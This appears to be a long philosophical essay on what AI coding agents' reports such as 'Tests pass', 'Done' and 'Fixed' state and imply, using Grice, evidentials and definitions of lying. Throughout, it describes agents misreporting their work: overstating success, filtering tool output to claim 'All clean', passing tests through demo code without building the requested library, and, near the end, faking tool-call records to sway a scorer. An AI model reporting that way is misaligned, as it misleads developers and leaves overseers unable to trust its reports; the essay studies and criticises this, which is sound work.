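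Liam's "He'll bring Indian", an example from Mandelkern and Dorst, is the best candidate for a plain assertion that does not imply the speaker has evidence. His listeners know this is little more than a guess, but they still take him to have some reason for naming Indian food rather than Thai. They expect weaker evidence because of the context, but they still expect some.

Gunlogson therefore seems to be right that the evidence inference comes with the assertion and is not an ordinary implicature. An agent with no evidence cannot fix the report "Tests pass" by adding a disclaimer. It has to replace the claim with a weaker one, such as "I don't know whether the tests pass."

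### Working out that the agent ran the tests

The implied check behaves like an ordinary implicature. Grice allows that a hearer may grasp an implicature intuitively, but requires that it could also be worked out by argument. The argument can draw on the meaning of the words, the maxims, the context and background knowledge, as long as the speaker and hearer both have this information and assume that the other does too.

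Suppose the developer in the date-parser example has just read "Done. Tests pass." The argument could run as follows:

1. The agent has written that the tests pass, but not how it found out.
2. The developer sees no sign that the agent is ignoring Quality, so he presumes that it has adequate evidence.
3. The normal evidence for this claim is a run of the tests on the finished code. The agent could get it with one command, and both sides know this.
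4. The developer's next decision depends on whether the agent has that evidence. If it ran the tests, he can go ahead and review the change. If it only read the code, he should run the tests himself first.
5. An agent with weaker evidence could have told him so in a few words, such as "not run yet". Quantity calls for those words, because it asks for as much information as the purpose requires.
6. The report contains no such words, and nothing suggests that the agent is holding information back.
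7. The developer concludes that the agent has the normal evidence: it ran the tests on the finished code and they passed.
8. The agent is in a position to foresee this conclusion and has done nothing to prevent it. It has therefore implicated that it ran the tests.

The last step follows the end of Grice's own pattern, where the speaker intends the hearer to draw the conclusion "or is at least willing to allow" it. (Whether an agent must intend anything in order to imply it is a further question.)

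Quality supports only the second step. Gunlogson illustrates what it requires by changing Grice's example about the friend in the South of France. Alice asks where Corinne lives, and Bob, who knows only the region, answers, "In Cannes." Gunlogson judges the answer uncooperative even if Corinne happens to live there. By the same standard, a developer is entitled to expect that an agent's report rests on adequate evidence rather than a lucky guess. But Quality does not determine what kind of evidence the agent needs. For a one-line change, a careful reading of the code might be enough. The developer infers from what the agent left out that the evidence was a test run.

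### What silence conveys

Grice analyzes a similar omission. Someone who says "X went into a house yesterday" suggests that the house was not X's own. The hearer might have expected the speaker to say how X was connected with the house, and assumes from the omission that the speaker was not in a position to do so. Grice explains this expectation by comparing information to money, which people often give without knowing how the recipient will use it. If a detail would let the hearer answer many further questions for himself, there is a presumption that the speaker should include it.

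An agent's evidence for "Tests pass" is a detail of this kind. It helps the developer decide whether to run the tests again and whether to put the change on a live system. It also helps him judge whether to suspect this edit if something breaks next week.

The developer takes the agent's silence about the tests to mean that it ran them. But "I ran them" would be just as useful to him as "I haven't run them", so the silence could also suggest that the agent can't claim to have run them. He doesn't read it that way because hearers tend to assume the normal case when a speaker doesn't say otherwise. Grice notes that "I broke a finger yesterday" suggests the speaker's own finger, although "a house" suggests somebody else's house. He does not explain the contrast, but a likely reason is that people who report a broken finger have usually broken one of their own.

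Marking only the exceptions also saves words. If 95 out of 100 "Tests pass" reports are based on a test run, marking the exceptions takes five notes and marking the normal cases takes 95.

When an agent doesn't say whether it ran the tests, how much a reader can infer depends on how reliably agents admit to not running them. Suppose that agents ran the tests for 80 out of 100 reports and never mention having done so. If they admit in 18 of the other 20 reports that they ran nothing, 82 reports contain no statement either way, and 80 of those, or about 98%, rest on a run. If they never admit it, all 100 reports omit this information, and only 80% rest on a run. The developer then learns nothing from the omission, because he would have estimated 80% before opening the report. An agent that writes "Tests pass" still implies that it ran them, since the steps above concern what a cooperative agent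 would have disclosed, but the implication is then poor evidence that it did.

The argument's conclusion is also somewhat indefinite, because the agent may have read the results of an automatic run on a server instead of starting one itself. Where several assumptions would each make sense of what the speaker said, Grice takes the implicature to be that at least one of them is true, with the list left open. The likely possibilities in the date-parser example all involve the agent seeing the result of a run on the finished code. That implication is true in history A, where the agent ran all 240 tests after its last edit, but false in history C, where it edited the code again after the run, and in history D, where it ran nothing. In history B, where it ran only the 12 parser tests, the answer depends on which tests the word "tests" covers.

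A reader can't tell from the report alone when its conclusion is false. Gunlogson argues that Quality is the only maxim a speaker can in practice break without the listener noticing. A listener can tell that a remark is irrelevant or long-winded by comparing it with the rest of the conversation, but only the speaker has direct access to his grounds for making it. An agent's grounds are less private than a person's because the trace records what the agent did, but a developer who relies only on the report is in the same position as any other listener.

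### Cancelling, adding and rewording

By itself, "The fix is in" might suggest that the agent has tested the fix. The agent can cancel that suggestion without contradicting itself by adding "I haven't run the tests."

"Tests pass; I haven't run them" is a harder case. It isn't contradictory either, but the developer will wonder how the agent knows. "I haven't run them" cancels the implication that the agent checked, but not the implication that it has evidence, so the developer looks for evidence of another kind. An explanation such as "I only changed a comment" may satisfy him. "Tests pass, but I have no evidence that they do" sounds much worse because it rules out any such explanation.

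A speaker can also cancel an implicature by naming it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Grice's work on perception. Saying that something looks red may suggest doubt about whether it is red, but the speaker can add that he doesn't mean to imply this. An agent could likewise write, "Tests pass, though I don't mean to imply that I ran them," which sounds stilted but makes sense.

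Silva regards such additions as apologies for what the speaker has already implied, not as cancellations. Whether this fits a task report depends largely on timing. Haziza distinguishes cancelling an implicature, which prevents it from arising, from retracting one that has already arisen. If the agent writes "not run" in the same sentence, the developer never believes that it ran the tests. If the developer has to ask "When did you run them?" before the agent admits that it didn't, the agent is retracting, and Silva's word "apology" fits. A disclaimer at the bottom of a long report may be a cancellation or a retraction, depending on whether the developer reads it before accepting the change.

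The developer's question is a sign that the agent implied something. Haziza points out that hearers challenge implicatures much as they challenge assertions. If Ann suggests a wine and Bob replies, "I don't drink cheap wine," she can fairly ask how he knows the wine is cheap, although he never said it was. Bob could have prevented the question by adding that he didn't know whether it was cheap, because denying knowledge of an implicature also cancels it. An agent that resumes a job from an earlier session's notes can do the same by saying, "The fix is in, but I don't know whether the last session ran the tests."

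Another test is to state the supposed implicature outright. This should add information, because an implicature is not part of what the words mean. "Tests pass; I ran them just now" adds information, whereas "I ran the tests and they passed; I ran them" repeats itself. If running the tests were part of what "Tests pass" means, the first report would sound repetitive too.

Grice also expects many implicatures to survive rewording, as long as the new words say the same thing and the implicature doesn't depend on the manner of speaking. An agent that writes "The test suite succeeds" or "All 240 tests pass" suggests that it ran the tests just as strongly as one that writes "Tests pass". "The tests should pass" suggests this less strongly, but it isn't a counterexample because it makes a weaker claim.

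### Does the agent mean anything by it?

One might object that the developer is only using background knowledge. He knows that agents usually run tests before reporting on them, so he concludes that this one did, much as he might conclude from wet umbrellas that it is raining, though no one has implied that it is.

The philosopher Kent Bach, whom Silva quotes, defends a general form of this objection. What a speaker says may reveal that he craves attention or hates his father, but on Bach's view he implicates these things only if they are part of what he means. Likewise, a developer can infer from "Tests pass" that the agent's software was working well enough to send a message, but nobody would call that an implicature.

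Bach is right that a hearer can infer much that a speaker does not imply. But the argument for the implied verification relies on what the developer needs in order to decide and what a cooperative agent would have told him, as well as on background knowledge. Suppose he finds "tests pass" in a scratch file that the agent kept for its own use. He might still guess from habit that it ran the tests. But he could not reason, as he can from a message addressed to him, that the agent would have told him if it hadn't, because in the scratch file, as with the wet umbrellas, nobody was telling him anything.

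The message also gives the developer grounds for complaint. If the agent in history D reports "Tests pass" to him, he can object that it should have mentioned that it ran nothing. He would have only himself to blame if he had relied on an opinion the agent left in a scratch file.

The objection keeps some force against anyone who, like Bach, requires a communicative intention behind every implicature. Grice requires only that the speaker be willing to let the hearer draw the conclusion. Silva requires even less, holding that the implication follows from the words, the context and the norms of conversation, whatever the speaker intended. On Grice's or Silva's account, the developer can say that the agent's report implied a run without first showing that the agent intended to imply one.

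### Does brevity excuse the omission?

Another objection is that reports should be short. Grice's maxims include "be brief," and a developer who reads the report instead of the log does not want the evidence for every claim. So perhaps he should conclude nothing when the agent doesn't mention its evidence.

Grice gives this objection some further support. He imagines a speaker who is asked whether something is so, and who volunteers that it is certain and lists the evidence. The listener may doubt that the speaker is as certain as he claims. If the speaker seems to do this on purpose, he conveys that the matter is controversial. An agent that wrote "Tests pass, I am completely certain of this, and here is the evidence" might have a similar effect. The risk is small when the evidence is routine, since a developer is unlikely to become suspicious after reading "240 passed".

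Both points explain why an agent that has run the tests need not say so, but not why an agent that hasn't run them should keep quiet. "I haven't run them" is only four words. In history B, "The 12 parser tests pass" is three words longer than "Tests pass" and lets the developer know exactly what the agent checked. In history C, the agent could write "Tests passed before my last edit." If admitting to weak evidence makes the developer doubt the report, that doubt is justified.

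Grice also treats some maxims as more urgent than others, and thinks a long-winded speaker deserves milder criticism than one who says what he believes to be false. Gunlogson goes further, arguing that when Quality conflicts with the demand for information, a cooperative speaker always gives less information. That is why "In Cannes" is a bad answer from Bob, even though it is as short and specific as Alice wants. An agent likewise cannot make up for inadequate evidence by being brief.

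The wish for brevity in fact strengthens the inference that an agent has done a check it doesn't mention. Because agents and developers both want short reports, an agent that has done the normal check can leave it out and rely on the developer to assume it was done. This works only if agents that haven't done the check say so. The objection succeeds where a report has no room for such a note, as in a status field that accepts only "pass" or "fail". The agent could not have added "not run" there, so the developer can conclude much less from its absence.

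## What "done", "fixed" and "tests pass" each state and imply

"Tests pass" implies that the agent ran the tests but doesn't state it. "I ran all 240 tests and they passed" does state it, while "Done" may have nothing to do with tests. The difference between stating and implying matters because a report is false only if something it states is untrue.

If a speaker can cancel part of a message without contradiction, that part is implied rather than stated. An agent can add "I haven't run them" to "Tests pass", so "Tests pass" only implies that the agent ran the tests. "I ran the tests" states it, because adding "but I didn't run them" would be a contradiction.

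### "The tests passed" and "tests pass"

"The tests passed" describes an event that could have happened only if someone ran the tests. "Tests pass" is in the present tense, which English also uses for what a thing would do if someone used it. A locksmith can say "This key opens the back door" about a key that nobody has tried yet, but not "This key opened the back door." In the same way, "Tests pass" can mean just that the tests would pass if someone ran them.

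The past tense has its own weakness, since it doesn't specify when the tests ran. After one successful run, "The tests passed" stays true even if a later edit breaks a test, which would make "Tests pass" false. A developer will normally take "The tests passed" to be about the finished code, but the words only imply that, because the agent could add "before my last edit" without contradicting itself.

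"I ran the tests" states that the agent ran the tests, but not whether they passed. The developer will assume they passed, because an agent that had seen a failure should have mentioned it.

None of these phrases states that the tests are good. A useful test compares what the code does with the right answer, and programmers call that comparison an assertion. A test without one will usually pass unless the code crashes, so "tests pass" can be true of tests that check very little. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) looked for assertions in 86,156 sets of changes that five coding agents had made to test files. In 80.2% they found either no assertion or only a weak one, such as a check that some result exists. That figure probably understates the tests' quality, since an agent may have added a few lines to a file that already had good assertions. Among files that the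 agents wrote from scratch, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, so newer agents may do better.

Good tests can also omit the most important feature. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, describes a social app for which Claude wrote 154 tests. They covered logging in, commenting, bookmarks and much else, but not posting, which is the app's purpose. A developer who read "All 154 tests pass" would naturally assume that they covered posting.

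An agent can also run a suitable check and then report more than it found. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and untidy formatting, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", which the agent reported as "All clean."

A later run, which found a formatting error, showed that Biome can print the same line alongside error messages. The line meant that Biome had looked at the files and changed nothing. A developer who inferred from "All clean" that the agent had run Biome would have been right. But the agent had filtered out the output that could have shown its claim to be false, so reading the rest hardly checked the claim.

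### "Fixed" and "I changed the parser"

"I changed the parser" states an action, and an agent that has just made the edit has all the evidence it needs. "Fixed" states an effect, that the bug no longer occurs, and the agent can be wrong about this even when it is certain that it made the edit.

In another case from Yang and colleagues, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that creates tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine split its instructions into pieces and skipped any that began with a comment, which all of them did. A different agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings, but the search page still requested 100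 results each time. Both agents had made the edits they described, so "I added the calls" and "I raised the default limit" would have been true.

The weaker phrase also has implications. If a developer reports a bug and the agent answers only "I changed the parser," the developer will assume that the change was meant to fix it. Under Grice's maxim of Quantity, the answer also suggests that the agent isn't in a position to claim more, since it didn't write "Fixed."

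"Fixed" also needs a different check from "Tests pass". The obvious one is to reproduce the bug before the edit and then show that the same input works afterwards. Running all 240 tests does this only if at least one of them was failing because of the bug. If they all passed while the parser was misreading dates, they could pass again whether or not the edit had helped. The run would show only that the agent hadn't broken anything the tests cover. So even in history A, where the agent ran every test after its last edit, it might have excellent evidence for "Tests pass" but little for "Fixed".

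### "Done"

What "Done" states depends on the request. If the developer wrote "Fix the date parser," then "Done" states that the parser is fixed and at most implies that the agent tested it. If he wrote "Fix the date parser and run all the tests," then "Done" also states that the agent ran the tests. In history D, where the agent ran nothing, "Done" would be true after the first request and false after the second. A reader therefore needs the request, as well as the report and the trace, to tell whether the report is true.

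Sometimes a user asks an agent only to check something. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a developer asked an agent to go through a finished piece of work item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and that the feature was functionally complete. Because the developer had asked for a check, the agent was stating the result of one. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error about a missing database column.

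A request can include more than the agent checks. In one case, an agent reported "Done" after seeing 225 tests pass, though it had uploaded its work to the wrong place. The user wanted it to update a particular pull request, which is a proposal to merge one branch, or line of work, into another. This pull request drew on a branch in a contributor's own copy of the project, but the agent had created a new branch in the main copy. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent's next attempt also went to the wrong copy, and Yang and colleagues record that it had to add a connection to the contributor's copy before the change arrived. The passing tests were evidence about the code, but not about where it had been uploaded. To check "Done", the agent needed to look at the pull request, as it eventually did.

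### 222 passing tests and no library

When an agent reports "Tests pass", the work can fall short of "Done" by much more than a misdirected upload. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working table component, which web pages use to show sortable rows of data, and asked them to rebuild it for a different web framework as a library (code that other programs can reuse). The instructions asked for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out one big demonstration program.

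Ma and colleagues used 222 tests to check whether the table behaved as it should. A library displays nothing by itself, so the tests ran on a small demo program that was supposed to call the library. They ran GitHub's Copilot agent nine times with each of two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In six of the 18 runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other 12, it could run the tests and see which ones failed, but could not read their code.

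The agents without access to the tests built real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests. Of the twelve agents with access, one never ran the tests, and its library passed 161. The other eleven libraries passed 221 or 222. Ma and colleagues then looked at four of the table's functions in each delivery: selecting rows, sorting them, resizing columns and navigating by keyboard. In seven of the eleven, the demo had its own version of at least one function, and the library's version was either missing or unused.

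They confirmed this by disabling the library's code and running the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code switched off. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail.

The agents' final messages didn't mention any of this. One GPT-5.5 agent reported that it had implemented the table, including "sorting, selection, resizing", and that 222 tests passed. It had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library at all. (Ma and colleagues' own scoring gave it 221.)

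The agent had very strong evidence for "Tests pass", because it had run a demanding set of tests that someone else had written. But four Claude runs also scored 222 with all four functions working through the library, so a near-perfect score was to be expected whether the library was used, unused or absent. Measured by the likelihood ratio, the score was strong evidence that the demo behaved correctly but almost no evidence that the library existed. An agent could have checked for the library by writing a second small program that used it.

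This was a small study of one task, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the problem is. The two models also differed a lot. Claude kept the library in use in four of its six runs with access to the tests, but the only GPT-5.5 agent that kept it in use was the one that never ran the tests.

Tests that an agent writes itself may be weaker evidence still. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on requests taken from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each agent submitted its work when it believed the request was complete, and the researchers then used hidden tests to check it. Agents tended to submit once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance that the work contained a mistake, probably because an agent that misunderstands a request writes the same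 misunderstanding into its tests.

The agents completed 95% of requests on average when they took them one at a time, so "Done" would usually have been right for a single request. But in chains of 20 requests that built on each other, they finished with everything working only 51% of the time. Cuadron and Gupta found that a request built on an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often.

### "Should", "must" and "the subagent reports"

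An agent that hasn't done the normal check can choose words that show that it hasn't. Linguists call such words evidentials. They indicate where a speaker's information comes from and often how sure the speaker is. *Evidentials and Relevance* (Ifantidou, 1994) gives English examples for observation ("I see him coming"), hearsay ("He is said to have done it") and inference ("John must have arrived").

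In English a speaker can leave the source out, but some languages don't allow it. Tuyuca, spoken in Colombia and Brazil, has five sets of verb endings for the purpose. In an example that Ifantidou takes from the linguist Barnes, the Tuyuca for "He played soccer" ends differently depending on how the speaker knows:

- *diiga apé-wi*: the speaker saw him play.
- *diiga apé-ti*: the speaker heard the game but didn't see it.
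- *diiga apé-yi*: the speaker saw evidence of it, such as his shoe print on the field.
- *diiga apé-yigi*: someone told the speaker.
- *diiga apé-higi*: the speaker thinks it reasonable to assume.

If English worked like this, an agent that wrote "Tests pass" would also have to indicate how it knew, though it could still pick the wrong ending. In history A, it would use the ending for something seen. In history C, where it saw the tests pass and then edited the code again, the shoe-print ending might fit best. An agent relaying a subagent's claim would need the ending for what someone else has said, and the agent in history D would probably need the one for assumptions.

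English speakers often leave the source of a claim to be inferred from context. In Ifantidou's example, "There are 2,712 beans in the bag" is a guess if a competitor at a fair says it and a reliable figure if it comes with the official results. "Tests pass" depends on context in much the same way, whereas "should", "must" and "reports" give some information about the source.

Von Fintel and Gillies, in *Must . . . stay . . . strong!*, argue that "It must be raining" is as strong a claim as "It's raining", and that "must" signals that the speaker inferred the rain and didn't observe it. Someone who sees people come in with wet umbrellas can say "It must be raining", while someone watching the downpour from a window says "It's raining". The inference may leave no room for doubt, as when a number is both prime and even and so must be 2. Mandelkern supports the point about strength, observing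 that speakers of both sentences aim to communicate that it is raining. Many linguists have treated the "must" sentence as the weaker claim, and some still do. Von Fintel and Gillies (2021) reply to them in *Still going strong*.

If von Fintel and Gillies are right, "The bug must be fixed now" does only half of what an agent in history D might want. It tells the developer that the agent has inferred the fix and hasn't seen it work, so he won't assume that there was a test run. But it still claims that the bug is fixed, and the agent needs evidence good enough for that claim. (The word "now" matters, because "The bug must be fixed" could also mean that somebody needs to fix it.)

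"Should" weakens the claim itself. "The tests should pass, but they may not" is sensible, while "The tests must pass by now, but they may not" is at best confused. "Should" also suggests that the agent hasn't seen the tests pass, because otherwise it would have reported the result.

A marker like this qualifies only the claim it is attached to. The agent that tested a plugin with a stand-in for the host program reported that it "should start normally" and asked the user to try again. Yang and colleagues accept that these words conveyed some of the uncertainty. But the agent also assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, which its 19-millisecond test could not establish. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have given the test result, mentioned the stand-in, and said that startup in the real program still had to be checked.

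When the main agent writes "The subagent reports that the tests pass", its sentence is true if the subagent did report this, even if half the tests fail. The source appears to be part of the claim, as in Ifantidou's example "Bill tells me she is ill." Ifantidou contrasts this with "Obviously, John left", which seems to be true if John left, whatever the speaker's evidence.

Readers may still think the main agent is vouching for a result it attributes to a subagent. *"X said that p"* commits a speaker to less than *"X knows that p"*, but *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ross and Pavlick, with 137 verbs, in which people tended to treat what followed the verb as true. A main agent that doesn't want to vouch for the result should therefore add "I haven't checked." It should also avoid "The subagent confirmed that the tests pass," because "confirmed" presents the result as established.

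Markers can also disappear as a claim moves from one agent to another. In a case from Yang and colleagues about an app that played no sound, an agent delegated part of the investigation to another agent, which suggested that one component *might* not be receiving any audio. In its final report, the first agent told the user that the component "doesn't carry audio data". Nothing in the records had identified that component as the cause. The user could not tell that the explanation came from another agent or that it had started as a possibility.

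### The phrases in the four histories

The table below assumes that the developer asked only for a fix to the date parser, that the bug is gone, and that all 240 tests would pass.

| Report | A: ran all 240 after the last edit | B: ran only the 12 parser tests | C: ran all 240, then edited again | D: ran nothing, read the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The tests passed" | True | True of the 12, false of all 240 | True, but wrongly implies a run on the finished code | False |
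| "Tests pass" | True, and so is the implied run | True, but the run covered only 12 tests | True, but the run is out of date | True, but there was no run |
| "Fixed" or "Done" | True, and checked if a test had caught the bug | As in A, if that test was among the 12 | True, but the check is out of date | True, but unchecked |
| "I changed the parser" | True, but says less than the agent knows | True | True | True |
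| "Tests should pass" | Wrongly suggests that there was no run | Fits the 228 tests that did not run | Fits | Fits, if the code gives good reason to expect it |

In D, changing "pass" to "passed" turns a true report into a false one. A developer who wants to be sure a run took place could therefore ask for reports in the past tense, but this wouldn't help him in C, where "The tests passed" is true but leaves out the later edit. He would do better to ask what ran, on which version of the code, and with what result.

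Running only the 12 parser tests is weaker evidence for "Tests pass" than running all 240, but it can be just as good for "Fixed". A test that catches a bug in the date parser is likely to be one of those 12, and the other 228 add little. Whether a check is adequate depends on the phrase the agent chooses as well as on what it ran.

### How often reports claim too much

These cases come from a collection of 20,574 sessions in which Tang and colleagues found episodes of developer pushback. The sessions cover 1,639 software projects whose developers had made their logs public. Misreporting by the agent made up a growing share of the pushback episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, although episodes of all kinds became rarer per message.

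Command-line sessions became more frequent over the period, which may explain part of the growth, because misreporting was more common with command-line agents (26.66% of episodes) than with agents inside a code editor (20.36%). When Tang and colleagues analyzed the two settings separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

Yang and colleagues began with 1,221 of the misreporting labels. They kept cases in which the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error, and compared each claim with the record of what the agent had done. They were able to classify 339 claims, and left out another 56 because the records didn't settle what had happened. The 339 fall into four categories, with a few claims in more than one:

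| Category | Claims | Share of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | "Done" after an upload to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | "All clean" from filtered output |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | A possible cause of silence reported as the cause |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 28 | 8.3% | A health result from an older version |

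In the largest category, 110 claims described work as complete when part of it was missing. In 71 others, the agent promised behavior that failed under a condition it had said it would handle. In another 56, the agent took a real but intermediate result, such as the plugin test, as proof that the whole thing worked. Most of these agents had done some real work but described it with a word like "Done" that implied they had done more, and few had made up work entirely.

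The 69.3% covers only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Overstated success is probably easier to notice than the other kinds, because the user tries the feature and it fails, whereas few people will check a file count by counting again. Overstated success could therefore make up a smaller share of all wrong claims.

Yang and colleagues based the 37.24% figure on randomly drawn sessions rather than on complaints, taking one report from each session. Of the 435 usable reports, 162 contained at least one unfaithful claim (62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more). One author judged each report against the record, and a second verified the judgments. The sessions all came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the rate may differ in private company projects. A report counted as unfaithful even if its only fault was minor.

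When users challenged a claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 further user messages, and three or fewer in half of the cases.

### When an inference is enough

A missing test alone isn't enough for the study to count a claim as unfaithful. Agents can learn things without testing them, and if every untested claim counted as unfaithful, the study would have measured how much agents test rather than how accurately they report.

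Yang and colleagues applied it to one sampled report in which an agent had used npm, a program that installs the packages a JavaScript project needs. The agent reported that the installation had generated package-lock.json, a file that lists the exact version of each package. According to the trace, the file didn't exist beforehand and the installation succeeded, but the agent never checked whether the file existed afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because npm normally creates the file. Yang and colleagues' automatic detector flagged the claim because nothing in the trace confirmed that the file existed.

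The annotators' judgment seems right. The agent in the "All clean" case also relied on what a program's output normally means, but its inference was weaker. A successful installation normally leaves the file behind, so success is strong evidence that the file exists. Biome can print "Checked 236 files" whether or not there are errors, so that message is little evidence that the code is clean. The agent with the package file also did all the checking a reader would expect, since hardly anyone who reads that npm generated a file assumes that the agent opened the folder to look.

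The same comparison applies to history D. If the agent edited only a comment, its inference that the tests still pass resembles the one about the package file, but if it rewrote the leap-year handling, the inference is much weaker.

Unlike the claim about the package file, "tests pass" leads a developer to expect that the agent ran something. If the agent only edited a comment and didn't run the tests, the report could still count as faithful under Yang and colleagues' rule, because the agent has good grounds for what it states. But the developer would wrongly believe that the agent had run the tests. Yang and colleagues' 37.24% therefore leaves out reports whose only fault is implying a check that the agent didn't do.

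## Whether a report the agent believes can still mislead

An agent that reads the code, concludes that the tests pass and reports "Tests pass" has not lied if it believes what it wrote. The developer may still come to believe, falsely, that the agent ran the tests. Philosophers disagree about what to call such cases, mostly because they disagree about how much the speaker's intention matters.

### Lying, deceiving and misleading

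According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement to another person that the speaker believes is false and intends that person to believe.

On the usual definition, a true statement can be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade really is in the cemetery. The prisoner has lied under this definition. An agent would also have lied if it believed its edit had broken a test and reported "Tests pass" to hide this, even if the edit turned out to be harmless.

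In *Lying and Deception*, Don Fallis notes that several philosophers no longer think a liar must intend to deceive. Even without that condition, the report in history D, where the agent read the code and ran nothing, is not a lie, because the agent believes what it states.

People can also create false beliefs by saying things they believe. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before. Jennifer Saul and others treat her answer as an attempt to mislead, not a lie. Jörg Meibauer would call it a lie, because he thinks a speaker lies if he uses a true statement to implicate something he believes is false.

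"Deceive" usually means causing a false belief on purpose. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* gives Ellin's broader use of the word, which includes true statements that mislead and inadvertent deception. Here, "deceive" refers only to deliberate cases, while "mislead" also includes inadvertent ones.

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* describes speakers who don't care whether what they say is true, unlike liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. An agent that reports "Tests pass" is indifferent in this way if it would have written that whatever it found in the code. If it would have reported a fault on finding one, it was not indifferent, even if reading the code was weak evidence that the tests pass.

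These definitions sort reports of "Tests pass" as follows:

| The agent's state when it writes "Tests pass" | What it is doing |
|---|---|
| Believes a test fails and wants the developer to think otherwise | Lying, even if the tests happen to pass |
| Would have written the same whatever it found | Speaking with indifference to the truth |
| Believes the tests pass, knows it ran nothing, and wants the developer to think it ran them | Trying to deceive without lying (lying, for Meibauer) |
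| Believes the tests pass, has no ground to think it ran them, and has no aim to hide this (history D) | Misleading, if misleading needs no intention |
| Wrongly believes that it ran the tests | Making an honest mistake, which can also mislead |

Under the usual definition of lying, a speaker can lie only to someone they take to be a person, so a subagent that knows it is writing to another program can't lie to that program. It could still lie to the developer through the program, as people can lie to a bank by typing false answers into a cash machine.

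### The argument in premises

In history D, the argument that the agent misleads the developer runs as follows:

1. By reporting "Tests pass", the agent conveys to the developer that it ran the tests on the finished code.
2. The agent did not run them.
3. The developer comes to believe, from the report, that the agent ran them.
4. Anyone who conveys a falsehood to a reader, and so brings the reader to believe it, misleads that reader. This holds even if the speaker's statement is true and the speaker believes it.
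5. So the agent misleads the developer.

The agent's report can mislead the developer even if the agent believes the tests pass, because the developer's false belief is about whether the agent checked. Mary's answer misleads John in the same way. She believes what she says about Valentino's illness, but John comes to believe something false about whether she has seen him.

An agent may also wrongly believe that it ran the tests. In a long session, the software may replace the agent's early steps with a summary to save space. If the summary includes "all tests passing" but omits when they passed, the agent may think the result covers a later edit. Its report then gives the developer the same false belief as the report in history D.

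The agent in history D could have written "not run", because nothing available to it suggests that a run took place. The mistaken agent had no reason to write that. If the developer asks, "Did you run the tests on the final version?", the agent in history D can truthfully answer no. The mistaken agent will answer yes, which is false but not a lie, because it believes the answer.

### Testing the factual premises

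The trace shows whether the agent ran the tests. The developer believes that it did, and that belief is false if the agent only read the code, even though reading was also a check that could have revealed a fault.

A report doesn't mislead a reader who disbelieves it because he distrusts the agent or has opened the trace. A lie, by contrast, is still a lie even if nobody believes it. But "misleading" can also describe a report that would give a false belief to a reader who took it in the normal way. Researchers who measure misleading reports generally use the word in this second sense, since they study the reports and not the people who read them.

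The claim that the agent *conveys* that a run took place is easier to dispute. Stokke cites Saul's point that a hearer may infer implicatures the speaker never intended. Stephen Neale, like Bach, holds that an implicature must be intended, so on his view an agent without that intention implicated nothing.

The premise doesn't depend on that dispute, because it requires only a wider sense of "convey" that covers any conclusion a reader is entitled to draw from a message addressed to them.

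An explicit agreement about what an omission means would make the report in history D false as well as misleading. If a development team agreed that any report without the words "not run" means that the agent ran the tests, leaving those words out would amount to stating that it had. The encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which Eric Meza, a prospective juror in California, stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated his silence as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury.

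### Does misleading require intention?

In ordinary use, something can be misleading without anyone intending it. A signpost that the wind has turned is misleading, although nobody meant to send walkers the wrong way. Ellin's inadvertent deception fits this use too. Intention matters more when people decide how much to blame a speaker. John would be angrier with Mary if she chose her answer to hide the date than if she had misheard the question.

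Some people will still want to reserve "mislead" for deliberate acts, which raises the question of whether an AI agent can act deliberately. It is enough here to say that an agent intends an effect if it chooses its words because they will produce that effect, and would have chosen different words otherwise. This definition leaves open whether the agent is conscious.

Some agents have behaved in a way that fits the definition. Smyth and colleagues describe an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Agents that expected the scorer to inspect their records tried out ways of tampering with those records. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. An agent has little reason to fake a record except to affect what its reader believes.

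A task report rarely provides evidence like this. Omitting "not run" could be meant to hide something, but it could equally come from a habit of writing short reports. An experimenter could tell these apart by giving agents the same task and telling them in one condition that the reader will see the trace, and in the other that the reader will see only the report. If the agents admitted to unfinished work only when the reader could find out anyway, that would be good evidence that they meant to hide it.

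The encyclopedia also quotes David Livingstone Smith, who defines lying by function rather than intention. He counts as lying any behavior whose function is to give others false information or to deprive them of true information. Most philosophers would find this too broad, since it makes withholding information a lie. But it suggests a question we can ask without first settling what agents intend, which is whether training favored reports that leave out unfinished work because readers rate those reports more highly.

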